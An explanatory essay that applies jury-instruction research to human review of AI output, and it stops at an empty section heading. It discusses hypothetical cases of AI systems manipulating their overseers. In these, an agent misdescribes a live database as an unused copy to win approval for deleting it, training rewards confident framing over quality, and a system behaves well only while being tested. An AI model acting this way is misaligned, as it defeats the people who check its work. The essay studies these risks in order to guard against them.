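# Protecting human overseers from manipulation by the AI-generated material they review

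## How can AI-generated material manipulate the person who reviews it?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check what AI systems produce or propose to do, and that their verdicts have consequences. For example, answers they rate highly shape the system's later training, and actions they reject do not go ahead. Reviewers, or overseers, are the people who rate, approve, reject or investigate AI-generated material. They range from online workers on hourly pay to safety researchers inside AI companies.

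Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, find that developers depend on human judgment at every stage of alignment training, the part of development meant to make AI systems behave as people want. People curate the data, state preferences between outputs, audit the system and oversee it in use. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement" and warn that inconsistent supervision can reward behavior that only looks good.

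Much of the AI-generated material that people review is prose, code or plans, and it often comes with an explanation of why it is right. Reading this material can distort the reviewer's judgment of it.

### Four kinds of review

The most familiar review job is rating outputs for use in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person might see two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Developers collect many such choices and train the system to produce more of what people chose. A rater might compare two programs written for the same purpose without running either. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives a similar example, in which people judging a piece of code may be unable to tell from reading it whether it will run.

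A reviewer may instead judge a debate, in which two AI systems that know more than the judge argue opposite sides. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot easily check themselves. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge, who had thought of neither point, then picks a winner.

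Requests for approval are another opportunity for manipulation. An AI agent carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and its operators may require it to get a person's consent before certain steps. For example, it might ask to delete a database that it describes as an unused copy. The reviewer sees the description and the command, and has perhaps a minute to decide.

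The last job is investigating alarms. Suppose an automated monitor flags an agent's change to a company's login code, and someone has to find out whether the change is harmless, a mistake or sabotage. UK AISI expects that any expensive or disruptive response to such an alarm will eventually need human confirmation. According to its agenda, investigators are handicapped by unfamiliarity with the code and by the difficulty of staying attentive when nearly every case is innocent.

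### The material under judgment is also an influence

The central difficulty in each of these jobs is that the reviewer must read the material to judge it. A reviewer who reads a fluent two-page case for deleting a database comes away with a new idea of what the database is for and judges the deletion by that idea, whereas measuring a weld does not change an inspector's idea of a good weld. Refusing to read the material would not solve this, because the reviewer would then have little to judge by.

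Psychologists have long studied some of the ways reading can mislead people. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name several that they expect to contaminate human feedback. With anchoring, a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate toward it, as when a risk assessment opens with "about 2 percent". Context effects shift people's preference between two options when an irrelevant third appears beside them. People also satisfice, meaning they stop searching once something seems good enough, so a reviewer who finds that the first two claims in a long report are correct may not check a third.

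AI-generated material can also manipulate a reviewer through framing, which is the wording, confidence, clarity and format in which content is presented. UK AISI observes that laypeople can judge an expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. This shortcut is reasonable with human experts as long as their manner tends to match their knowledge. It is much less useful with a language model, which can write like an expert even on matters where it is wrong. Reviewers who know too little to check the content directly need the shortcut most.

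### Good reasons, trained approval and deception

For the purposes of oversight, manipulation is influence on a reviewer's judgment by means other than giving good reasons, whether or not the AI system intends it. Many philosophers define the word more narrowly. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) adopts a definition on which manipulation is intentional and covert, and exploits weaknesses in how a person decides. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) defines covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences. Requiring intent and covertness leaves out cases that matter to a reviewer. A confident tone may sway even someone who knows that it sways people, and a wrongly approved deletion destroys the same data whether or not the system aimed to get the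 approval.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives a counterexample to the broad definition of manipulation as whatever bypasses rational thought. People often accept testimony without reasoning it through, simply because they find the source credible. A defender of the definition must reply that a source's good record is itself a good reason to believe it. A reviewer who accepts a claim because the system has been accurate on similar claims is not being manipulated, but a reviewer who accepts it because it sounds like something an accurate system would write may be. In practice, these two reasons are hard to separate, and *A Mechanism-Based Approach* concedes that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to sustain because many exchanges contain both.

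Three cases still need separating, and the request to delete a database can serve for all of them.

In honest persuasion, the agent says that the database is an unused copy and attaches the access log, which shows no reads for a year. The reviewer can check the log and is right to change their mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from other influence because it succeeds only if the evidence holds up under the person's scrutiny. Oversight needs this kind of influence, because a process that made reviewers immune to all persuasion would also stop them from accepting correct explanations of things they had misunderstood.

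In the second case, the agent is persuasive because training rewarded approval. It writes its request in a brisk, assured style and leaves out its doubts because such requests won approval in the past. A rater's score can be written as *s = q + f*, where *q* is the real quality of an output and *f* is what its framing adds. Training pushes *s* up without measuring *q* separately, so wherever *f* is easier to raise than *q*, scores will improve faster than quality. Averaging over more raters removes the errors peculiar to each of them, but it leaves *f* in place if most people respond to the same features, so researchers here worry about systematic errors.

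AI-generated material can mislead a reviewer without anyone intending it to. Irving and Askell distinguish this from intentional deception because a system trained on human judgments may have no idea of truth apart from the answers people call best. They add that it could still exploit human bias in complicated ways, for instance by learning to put policy arguments in coded racial language because the arguments then sound more convincing. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend this concern to AI agents that do safety research. Much of that research consists of tasks without clear criteria, on which human judgment is systematically flawed, so the agents could produce compelling but badly misleading safety assessments even without sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on more human feedback would not be enough to fix this,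 because on such tasks a person's approval does not indicate that the work is correct.

In the third case, deliberate deception, the agent describes the database as an unused copy while treating it in its own plan as the live record of what the agent did yesterday. Following earlier work, *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) distinguishes persuasion from deception by whether the system acts as though the claim it promotes is true. This test requires no view about machine minds, and it covers deception through carefully chosen true statements as well as lies. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) reports a similarly simple test for intent, under which a system intends an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognize the outcome, predicts that its action will cause it, and stands to gain from it.

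The reviewer sees only the sentence "this database is an unused copy", which may be identical in all three cases. The difference matters more to whoever designs the review. A habit learned in training should show up in ordinary outputs, where testers can measure it and correct for it. But a system that deceives on purpose might behave well during the test or adapt its story to the reviewers' protections.

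### The courtroom comparison

Courts have long had to put partisan and sometimes misleading material before ordinary people and get a sound verdict from them. In an American jury trial, the judge settles questions of law, including which evidence the jurors may hear, and the jurors decide what happened. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable, and relevant evidence is admissible unless some rule excludes it. Many of the exceptions exist because jurors are fallible. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury (among other things) substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof. Other rules restrict evidence of out-of-court statements and past convictions, and the use of a person's character to show that they acted in keeping with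 it.

A person reviewing an AI's work may learn that a summary they have just read is unreliable, and must then assess the underlying work on its merits. Courts face much the same problem with inadmissible evidence, which is evidence that the rules forbid the decision-maker to use. The judge who keeps it from the jury is a gatekeeper, a person or system that decides what the final decision-maker will see. Sometimes the jury hears it anyway, as when a witness blurts out that the defendant has been in prison before. The judge then gives an instruction to disregard, an order to decide the case as if the jurors had not heard it. In trials without a jury, the judge who excludes a piece of evidence may go on to decide the case after seeing it.

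Irving and Askell argued in 2019 that alignment methods rest on an untested assumption, that people will give good answers to the questions put to them. Only experiments on people could test it, so they called for social scientists to run them and named law among the neighboring fields that could help. Since the AI systems of the time could not yet debate in ordinary language, they proposed using two human debaters, one of them lying, and a human judge. Each experiment would test whether the winning strategy is honest. An honest debater's victory over a clumsy liar would not settle this, because a practiced liar might still win. In one design, only the debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog. They argue about what it shows, and at the end each may reveal a single pixel to the judge, the only part of the exchange that cannot be a lie. Irving and Askell also wanted to know whether training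 improves judges, whether teams do better than individuals, and whether some styles of argument are easier to judge than others.

Cullen O'Keefe made the legal parallel explicit in an Alignment Forum post, *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*. O'Keefe reasoned that evidence law is one of the few sets of rules for high-stakes argument before human judges that aim mainly at truth. He suggested that researchers could study the rules as a record of which arguments tend to mislead fact-finders. They could also copy the structure, either by training AI debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator screen out violations before the judge sees them. A newsletter writer commented beneath the post that this seemed sensible, but that rules made for deciding guilt may not carry over.

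The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda covers this problem under the heading "systematic human error". The problem involves a model that knows more about its task than the people rating its outputs, who may have help from weaker AI systems. The quality of the outputs is knowable in principle, and the raters' judgments go back into training. UK AISI treats arranging this process so that the outputs end up good as a question of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with setting rules so that a group of fallible or self-interested parties reaches a good result. Its candidate measures include weighting ratings by the rater's confidence, letting raters confer, giving them more time and letting them question the model. Funding has since become available for alignment research in general. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27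 million and lists cognitive science among the fields of the first 60 projects.

### How a mock jury study works

Two questions about courtrooms bear directly on reviewers: whether people can ignore evidence when told to, and how much an expert's manner of presenting evidence, as distinct from the evidence itself, affects the verdict. Researchers cannot rerun a real trial with one exhibit removed, so they rely largely on mock jury studies, in which volunteers read, hear or watch a trial, usually an invented or simplified one, and give a verdict.

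To study the first question, researchers write a case in which the rest of the evidence is fairly evenly balanced, so that one disputed item, such as a wiretap recording, can change the verdict. They then randomly assign volunteers to versions of the case. The control group gets the trial without the recording. A second group hears the recording, and the judge admits it. A third hears the same recording, but the judge orders the jurors to disregard it. If *C*, *A* and *D* are the shares of guilty verdicts in the three groups, then *A − C* is the effect of the recording when jurors may use it, and *D − C* is the effect that remains when they are told to disregard it.

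Without the control group, a researcher could not tell how much of the recording's influence remains after the judge's instruction. Suppose that 30 percent of the control group convict, 60 percent convict when the judge admits the recording, and 45 percent convict when the judge tells them to disregard it. A researcher who ran only the last two groups would see convictions drop by 15 points and might report that the instruction works. But convictions are still 15 points higher than in the control group, so half of the recording's influence remains. A perfect instruction would bring *D* down to *C*, and one that backfired would push *D* above *A*. Asking the jurors whether they ignored the recording is a poor substitute for this comparison, since people can be sincerely mistaken about what influenced them.

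To answer the second question, the researcher holds the content fixed and varies the framing. The same expert reports the same fingerprint match, hesitantly in one version and with complete assurance in another. Because participants are randomly assigned to a version, a reliable difference between the groups' verdicts must come from the delivery. Better designs also vary the quality of the expert's method. Jurors who like confidence may still be able to tell sound science from unsound, and testing this requires a study that includes both.

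A mock trial usually has no right answer because the defendant is invented, so researchers have to use the control group's verdict as the standard. Experiments on AI review can use a stricter standard. Irving and Askell asked for tasks where the experimenters know the truth and the judge does not. With such tasks, researchers can plant outputs they know are bad and measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of those outputs that reviewers wrongly approve.

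## Can jurors and judges ignore evidence they have been told to disregard?

In one of the earliest mock jury studies, jurors gave a fact more weight after the judge told them to disregard it. In the 1950s, the University of Chicago jury project had thirty juries of adults eligible for jury service listen to a recorded trial in which a woman injured in a car crash sued the driver of the other car. The driver was fairly clearly to blame, and 28 of the juries found for the woman. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) reports that juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned the driver had no insurance, and $37,000 when they learned the driver was insured and heard no objection. Juries awarded an average of $46,000 when they learned the driver was insured, but heard an objection and were told by the judge to disregard the insurance.

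Mentioning insurance therefore added $4,000 to the average award when nobody objected and $13,000 when the judge told jurors to ignore it. Dale Broeder, who published the results in 1959, concluded that the objection and instruction had drawn attention to the insurance. These averages are unreliable because the thirty juries were split into three groups of about ten, so one generous jury could raise a group's average substantially.

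Wistrich and colleagues cite later experiments in which the instruction to disregard evidence backfired, did nothing, worked partly or worked completely. In a few, jurors overcorrected and treated the side that had asked for the instruction better than if they had never heard the evidence.

A 1997 experiment by Saul Kassin and Samuel Sommers found that the effect of telling mock jurors to disregard a piece of evidence depended on the judge's reason for excluding it. College students read a summary of a weak murder case against a man accused of killing his estranged wife and a neighbor. Without a wiretap recording in which he incriminated himself, 24 percent voted to convict. When the judge admitted the recording, 79 percent did. When the judge excluded it because the police had no warrant, 55 percent voted to convict, compared with 24 percent when the judge excluded it because it was mostly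 inaudible.

The share of the influence that an instruction removes is *(A − D)/(A − C)*, where *C* stands for the control group, *A* for admitted and *D* for disregard. The ruling about the warrant removed 44 percent of the influence (24 of 55 points), and the ruling about the inaudible tape removed all of it.

### What the combined studies of jurors found

In a meta-analysis titled *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 175 hypothesis tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and an instruction to disregard it did not eliminate the effect. They described the remaining effect as small but "quite robust", and found it whether the evidence favored the defense or the prosecution. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in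 *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, still take this pattern as their starting point.

In the meta-analysis, excluded prosecution evidence kept more of its influence when the judge gave no reason or said it was obtained illegally than when the judge called it unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant. These studies also differed in other ways, so the meta-analysis alone cannot show that the reason caused the difference. The wiretap experiment is better evidence on this point because its groups read the same case and differed only in what they learned about the recording. However, Kerri Pickel found in 1995 that mock jurors disregarded a defendant's earlier conviction only when the judge did not explain the legal rule.

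Steblay and colleagues also looked at evidence that one side contested and the judge then admitted. The dispute drew attention to the evidence, which then had a significant effect on verdicts. This complicates the arithmetic above, because an objection may raise *A* as well as *D*. Kassin and Sommers's judge admitted the recording over the defendant's objection, so some of the 79 percent may reflect the argument about the recording, and the instruction may look more effective than it was. In the Chicago study, nobody objected in the group that was free to consider the insurance, which could explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. Similarly, in AI oversight, if a monitor flags a passage in an agent's report and a supervisor then clears it, the reviewer may give the passage more weight than if nobody had flagged it.

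Jurors' ability to disregard evidence also varies with the kind of evidence, which an average over 48 studies does not show. In two experiments from 2009, participants listened to a recording of a theft trial that included testimony favoring the prosecution. The researchers varied whether the judge admitted this testimony and whether its details were neutral or unusual (odd in meaning in the first experiment, odd in form in the second). Jurors ignored the neutral testimony when the judge excluded it. Excluded testimony with unusual details still shifted their judgments toward guilt, compared both with the control group and with jurors who had heard the neutral version.

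These experiments concern one theft case, but they fit Wistrich and colleagues' broader conclusion from the literature that striking or emotional information is harder to set aside. AI-generated material can easily contain such information. A reviewer who learns that a safety report is unreliable may discount its summary statistics but still remember its one vivid example of the system refusing to help a criminal.

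People's ability to disregard evidence also depends on how strong the other evidence is. Stanley Sue and colleagues found in 1973 that an inadmissible recording biased mock jurors who had been told to disregard it when the other evidence against the defendant was weak. When the other evidence was strong, the recording had no effect on the verdict. Reviewers of AI output often have little other evidence, because they depend most on the system's own account for tasks they cannot easily check.

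### Experiments on sitting judges

Courts generally assume that judges, unlike jurors, can disregard inadmissible evidence. When a judge hears such evidence and decides a case without a jury, appeal courts presume that the judge ignored it. This is plausible because judges know why the rules exist and have years of practice applying them, but only one experiment had tested the assumption before 2005. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos found in 1994 that judges could not disregard inadmissible evidence that a defendant had taken safety measures after an accident. The evidence influenced them about as much as it influenced ordinary adults.

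Wistrich and colleagues recruited 265 judges at five judicial conferences and gave them anonymous questionnaires about invented cases. For each case, one group read a version with inadmissible information and another read the same case without it. In most of the cases, the judges who saw the information first had to rule on whether it was admissible, so the experiment could test whether they followed their own rulings.

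One scenario was a contract dispute in which a freelance consultant named Jones claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer credit over breakfast. A waitress thought she had overheard the two sides discussing it, and the studio's owner, the only other person at the meeting, was in a coma. Of the 45 judges who had only this information, 25 (56 percent) found for Jones.

The other judges also read part of a recorded conversation in which Jones told his lawyer that he had become nervous and never asked for the credit. The rest of the recording made clear that the lawyer was giving legal advice, which attorney-client privilege keeps confidential. Twenty-four judges ruled the conversation privileged and excluded it, but only seven of them (29 percent) then found for Jones. Twelve judges ordered the studio's opponents to hand over the recording, and three of them (25 percent) found for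 him. The judges who excluded the conversation decided much like those who let it in. Some seem to have expected this difficulty, because they wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew an extra answer box marked "recuse self".

The judges did much better with an inadmissible confession. A masked man had robbed a convenience store, and police found a suspect whose car, build and clothes roughly matched the description. Nine of the 51 judges who read only the admissible evidence (18 percent) convicted him. In the other version, the suspect asked twice for a lawyer, but the police refused and kept questioning him. Two hours later he confessed and mentioned that he had thrown away the mask and gun outside the store, a detail the police had not given him. Of the 54 judges who read this version, 53 excluded the confession, and 11 of those 53 (21 percent) convicted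 him.

This is an impressive result, because the confession left little doubt that the suspect was guilty and the control group's conviction rate was low enough to leave plenty of room for an increase. But the sample was too small to rule out even a moderate influence. If the confession had raised the conviction rate by 30 percentage points, the experiment would have had a 93 percent chance of detecting at least a marginally significant difference. The chance would have been about 67 percent for a 20-point effect and only 26 percent for a 10-point effect (these last two figures are reversed in the article, evidently by mistake).

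In the full results below, the first five kinds of information swayed the judges. Settlement demands take up two rows because the researchers tested a low demand and a high one.

| Information the judges had to ignore | Decision | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's settlement demand: $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's settlement demand: $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
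| Privileged conversation with a lawyer | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of an alleged rape victim | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had agreed not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What a police search turned up | Found the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

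Where judges ruled on admissibility, the last column covers only those who ruled against using the information. The evidence is weaker for some of the five failures than for others. The effect of the old fraud convictions was only marginally significant (*p* = 0.075). The sentencing scenario had only about 13 judges in each group, though the groups differed sharply. Twelve of the 13 control judges chose the minimum of 78 months, and the researchers dropped the thirteenth for going below it. Of the 13 judges who had refused to let the prosecution use the forbidden facts, only six chose the minimum.

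The averages for the settlement demands also overstate the typical effect, because a few very large awards pull them up. The low demand lowered the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high one raised it from $700,000 to $1 million. These shifts are still large, given that the judges' questionnaire included an explicit reminder that the demands were inadmissible.

### Why did the judges succeed in two cases?

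Both successes involved constitutional rights, so perhaps judges take constitutional rules more seriously. Wistrich and colleagues doubt this because they see no reason why judges would treat the attorney-client privilege with less care than a suspect's right to a lawyer.

Wistrich and colleagues find it more promising that the two decisions were open to appeal. A higher court can easily review a conviction or a finding that the police had good reason to search a car. It has much less scope to review an award for pain and suffering, a sentence within the normal range or an acquittal. Judges may be more careful where a mistake could lead to a reversal. This explanation fits all seven scenarios, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results and say it needs more data. The judges were also answering anonymous questionnaires about invented cases that nobody would appeal. The explanation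 therefore works only if the prospect of review in real cases had already made them habitually careful with such questions.

A third possibility is that judges sometimes follow a rule of thumb that knowing the outcome doesn't affect. In the search case, a police officer said he had smelled burnt methamphetamine in a parked car. One group of judges decided whether to grant a warrant, and another decided whether the search was legal after learning that it had turned up ten pounds of the drug and a murder weapon. Almost every study of hindsight finds that knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable, but here it made hardly any difference to the judges' decisions. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have a rule of thumb for vague claims about smelling drugs and apply it without estimating how likely the search was to succeed.

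This account is less convincing for the confession, where judges had to weigh ambiguous evidence of guilt. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that these judges may have noticed the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger proof before convicting. But judges in the contract dispute could have made the same correction, since they knew which side the recording favored and had an equally simple choice between two verdicts.

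Another possible explanation is which side the evidence helped. The confession and the search results helped the prosecution, while the sexual history helped the defendant. Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981), in *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, found a similar asymmetry among mock jurors, who were swayed only toward acquittal. But in the judges' study, the facts that lengthened sentences also worked against the defendant, and Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence kept its influence whichever side it helped.

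The seven scenarios differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. A better experiment would keep the case and the evidence the same and vary only whether the judge expected a review. If the prospect of appeal protects judgment, an AI company could tell its reviewers in advance that it will re-examine a sample of their decisions. If rules of thumb protect it instead, the company would do better to set fixed rules for common kinds of request.

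### Reducing the influence and removing it

Lawyers have long been cynical about instructions to disregard. In 1949 the Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson called the belief that they cure prejudice an "unmitigated fiction", and judges and scholars still quote the phrase. The best-known defense of these instructions, law professor David Sklansky's *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013), argues that they probably work, though imperfectly and better in some conditions than in others.

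Sklansky first distinguishes forgetting from disregarding. Nobody can forget a confession on command, but a judge asks jurors only to leave it out of their reasoning. All legal rules assume that people can base a decision on some facts and put others aside. Sklansky also distinguishes whether an instruction works perfectly from whether it works at all. Trials have many other sources of error, and he thinks an imperfect instruction is good enough if the errors it leaves add little to the rest.

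He also argues that many experiments cannot answer the second question. Some compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. These studies measure *D* and *C* but not *A*, so they can show that some influence remains but not how much the instruction removed. Sklansky likens this to testing a drug by giving it to sick people and comparing them with people who were never ill.

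Other experiments tested instructions that could hardly have worked. In one, the judge told mock jurors to use a defendant's earlier conviction only "to the extent it helps in determining the identity" of a bank robber. A juror could follow that instruction and still reason that a man who had robbed before had probably robbed again. Jurors may also fail to notice or remember an instruction. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024), a judge's instruction about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. But only 6.5 percent of participants mentioned the instruction when asked to summarize what the judge had told them, and 25 percent said they did not remember receiving it.

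Sklansky lists 33 published experiments with widely varying results, and complains that scholars remember the instructions' failures better than their successes. For example, a study at the London School of Economics found that an instruction eliminated the effect of a defendant's earlier conviction. Later authors wrote that the instruction in that study had worked in only one of the two cases tested, only slightly, or not at all. Sklansky suspects that publication bias also favors reports of failure, since researchers in this field mostly set out to show that inadmissible evidence biases jurors. He also thinks deliberation makes instructions more effective, and most of the experiments left it out.

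Skeptics read much of the same evidence differently. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* reproduces part of a legal brief about recorded police interrogations in which a detective tells the suspect that the police have the right person. The brief argues that courts should cut such remarks from the recording because telling jurors not to treat them as evidence of guilt would not work. It relies heavily on the meta-analysis, quoting its conclusion that instructions "do not effectively eliminate" the use of inadmissible evidence. It also quotes Sklansky's statement that evidentiary instructions do not work, without mentioning that he was describing the conventional view to reject it.

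Both sides can accept the meta-analysis. Skeptics emphasize that some influence survives the instruction, and Sklansky emphasizes that it is small on average. They differ more over the individual experiments. If people could not put evidence aside, it would be hard to explain why verdicts returned to the control group's level after the judge excluded the inaudible tape or the neutral testimony, or why judges were so good at disregarding the confession. These results fit Sklansky's view easily, but the Chicago study and other cases where the instruction backfired are harder to reconcile with it. So are judges' failures to follow rulings they had just made, since a confusing instruction cannot explain them.

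However, Sklansky's point about missing comparison groups applies to the judges. The researchers did not assign anyone to treat the privileged conversation as admissible. The twelve judges who admitted it chose to do so, probably in part because they found it more relevant than their colleagues did. Comparing 29 with 25 percent therefore cannot show how much excluding the conversation helped. The experiment is strong evidence that the judges did not eliminate the conversation's influence, but weak evidence about whether they reduced it.

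Courts sometimes find a partly effective instruction inadequate. In *Bruton v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that an instruction could not protect a defendant from the confession of a co-defendant who did not testify, because the risk that jurors would fail to follow it and the consequences for the defendant were too great.

The same distinction matters in human oversight of AI. Suppose a warning removes 44 percent of a misleading explanation's influence, as the ruling about the warrant did for the wiretap. That may be enough to prevent a mistake when a reviewer is making a single decision with good independent evidence. It is less reassuring when thousands of ratings are used in training, because training would still reward misleading explanations to the extent that the remaining 56 percent raises their scores.

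## Why do instructions to disregard fail, and do better instructions work?

An instruction to disregard evidence can fail because people are unable to follow it or because they do not want to. When a company's reviewers keep relying on an AI system's explanation after learning that it is wrong, the remedy depends on the cause. A better reason to ignore the explanation might be enough if the reviewers have decided that it is still useful, but it will not help if they are already trying to ignore it and failing.

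### Suppressed thoughts that return

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that trying not to think of something can bring it to mind. On his account, suppression involves two mental processes. One is a deliberate search for other things to think about, which takes effort. The other is a nearly automatic check for the unwanted thought, which has to keep that thought easy to recall to recognize it. When a person is tired, hurried or busy, the search weakens while the check continues, so the thought comes to mind more easily than if the person had never tried to suppress it.

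In 1987, Wegner and colleagues asked students to say whatever came into their heads for five minutes without thinking of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they failed. Wistrich and colleagues report that the students thought of the bear more than once a minute. The researchers then lifted the ban for another five minutes. In the doctoral dissertation *Judicial Instructions and the Juror's Ability to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (2011), Hougham notes that thoughts of the bear became more frequent during this second session but tailed off in every other session.

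The theory predicts that instructions to disregard evidence will work worst when jurors are under mental strain, and that some of the damage will appear only after jurors stop trying to suppress what they heard. Emotional material may be especially hard to suppress. In a 1997 experiment by Edwards and Bryan, the rebound was worse when inadmissible evidence was emotionally charged than when the same information was presented plainly.

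But the white bear experiment measured only whether the thought came back. A thought can return without changing a verdict, as Sklansky's distinction between forgetting and disregarding implies.

### Resistance to being told what to think

People also resist orders. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of psychological reactance, people who lose a freedom they thought they had want it back, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive to them. In one experiment, people liked a piece of music more after researchers removed it from their choices. In another, people who had supported a position largely turned against it when told they had no choice but to agree. A juror who believes that weighing the evidence is the jury's job may resist an order to ignore some of it for the same reason.

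If reactance is the problem, a strong instruction should work less well than a weak one. Wolf and Montgomery found this in 1977, when inadmissible testimony biased mock jurors' verdicts after a strong admonition but not after a weak one. A thesis titled *When Objections Backfire* adds that the strongly admonished jurors reported a greater desire to consider the testimony.

A mock civil trial gave a more mixed result. In 2005, Lee, Krauss and Lieberman varied how strongly the judge told mock jurors to ignore hearsay. The strong instruction made jurors more confident in the plaintiff's case and more willing to award punitive damages, but it did not change their verdicts on liability or the amounts they awarded. About 80 percent of the control group already found for the plaintiff, so that share had little room to rise.

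Reactance and suppression could each explain why the instruction backfired in the Chicago insurance study, so a backfire alone cannot show which one caused it. Researchers could separate them by varying the tone of the instruction and how distracted the jurors are. A harsher tone should mainly increase reactance, and distraction should mainly increase the rebound from suppression.

### Absorption into a story of the case

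Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story about what happened and why, then choose the verdict that best fits the story. An item that enters the story can change how jurors interpret the other evidence. Suppose jurors hear that a murder suspect confessed, and then hear that he left a party early. His leaving now looks like part of a plan. If the judge strikes the confession, the jurors may set it aside and still think he left the party to commit the murder.

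One prediction is that inadmissible evidence will change how people see the admissible evidence. The wiretap experiment in *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury* (Kassin and Sommers, 1997) offers some support. Mock jurors read a 23-paragraph trial summary and turned a dial after each paragraph to show whether it made the defendant seem guilty or innocent. According to Hougham, those who learned that the police had recorded the call illegally gave more "guilty" responses to later evidence than the control group did. Afterwards, they did not name the recording as an influence. However, the dial may partly have measured jurors' overall view of the defendant, in which case it would be weaker evidence of how they interpreted each new item.

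A second prediction, that evidence is harder to remove once people have connected it with other evidence, has less support. Schul and Burnstein found in 1985 that people could discount information only if they had stored the items separately. But in 1990, Schul and Manzury asked some mock jurors to think about how the testimonies fitted together and others to memorize who had said what, and both groups discounted an invalid testimony equally well. In 2005, Mallard and Perkins had a single witness give both admissible and inadmissible testimony, expecting jurors to connect the two, but jurors did no worse than when the testimony came from two witnesses. These null results are only weak evidence against the theory, because people may build a story whether or not a researcher encourages them to.

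A reviewer of AI output could face this problem whenever an agent summarizes its own work. A reviewer who reads the summary first may interpret each line of the activity log as an illustration of it, and withdrawing the summary later would not undo that interpretation.

### What it takes to correct a judgment

In 1994, Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used the term mental contamination for unwanted judgments, emotions or behavior that result from unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. They also set out a sequence of conditions for correcting it, which Stafford (2016) redrew as a diagram in *The process of mental contamination and mental correction*. People must notice the unwanted influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgment to adjust it. If any condition is missing, the correction is likely to fail.

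A reviewer who would have put the risk of some action at 10 percent might put it at 5 after reading an AI system's invented figure of 2 percent. To correct this after learning that the figure was invented, the reviewer has to realize that it affected their estimate, care enough to revise it, and know that it lowered the estimate by 5 points. Adding 2 points would leave the estimate too low at 7 percent, and adding 10 would make it too high at 15. The reviewer can't observe the estimate they would have made without the figure, so they have to guess how much to correct.

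People can fail to notice that evidence has influenced them. Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, gave mock jurors a murder trial with a confession that police had obtained under high or low pressure. According to The Jury Expert, a legal periodical, even jurors who rated the confession as less voluntary and believed it had not affected their decision were more likely to convict than jurors who had read no confession.

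In an experiment that Linda Demaine published in 2008, one group of mock jurors received a terse order to disregard an answer, and a second received an elaborate order to put it out of their minds. A third received a "neutralization" instruction, which warned that the evidence might bias them even if they thought they had disregarded it and told them to adjust their verdict. The second and third groups responded similarly, while the first responded more like jurors who were free to use the evidence. Hougham notes that the first group was just as motivated to disregard the evidence but less aware of how it might affect their later judgments. Wanting to correct for the evidence was apparently not enough. The result also counts against the worry that a longer instruction must do harm by drawing attention to the evidence.

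Other experiments suggest that people misjudge the size of the influence. Schul and Goren found in 1997 that strong evidence led to harsher judgments than weak evidence when jurors could use it. When jurors had to ignore the evidence, those who had read the strong version judged the defendant less guilty than those who had read the weak one. Schul and Goren proposed that people expect strong evidence to sway them more, and so overadjust. Sommers and Kassin (2001), in *On the Many Impacts of Inadmissible Testimony*, proposed that people who enjoy effortful thinking are especially prone to overadjusting.

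Wilson and Brekke's framework can explain almost any of these outcomes, which makes it appealing but is also a weakness. Their survey of earlier experiments, quoted in the blog post *Overcoming Bias*, found "a wide range of seemingly contradictory effects" when researchers warned people about biasing information. A theory with four conditions can explain that range after the fact by saying a different condition was missing each time. To test the theory, researchers have to measure the conditions separately, as Demaine did with motivation and awareness.

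### Are people unable to ignore evidence or unwilling to?

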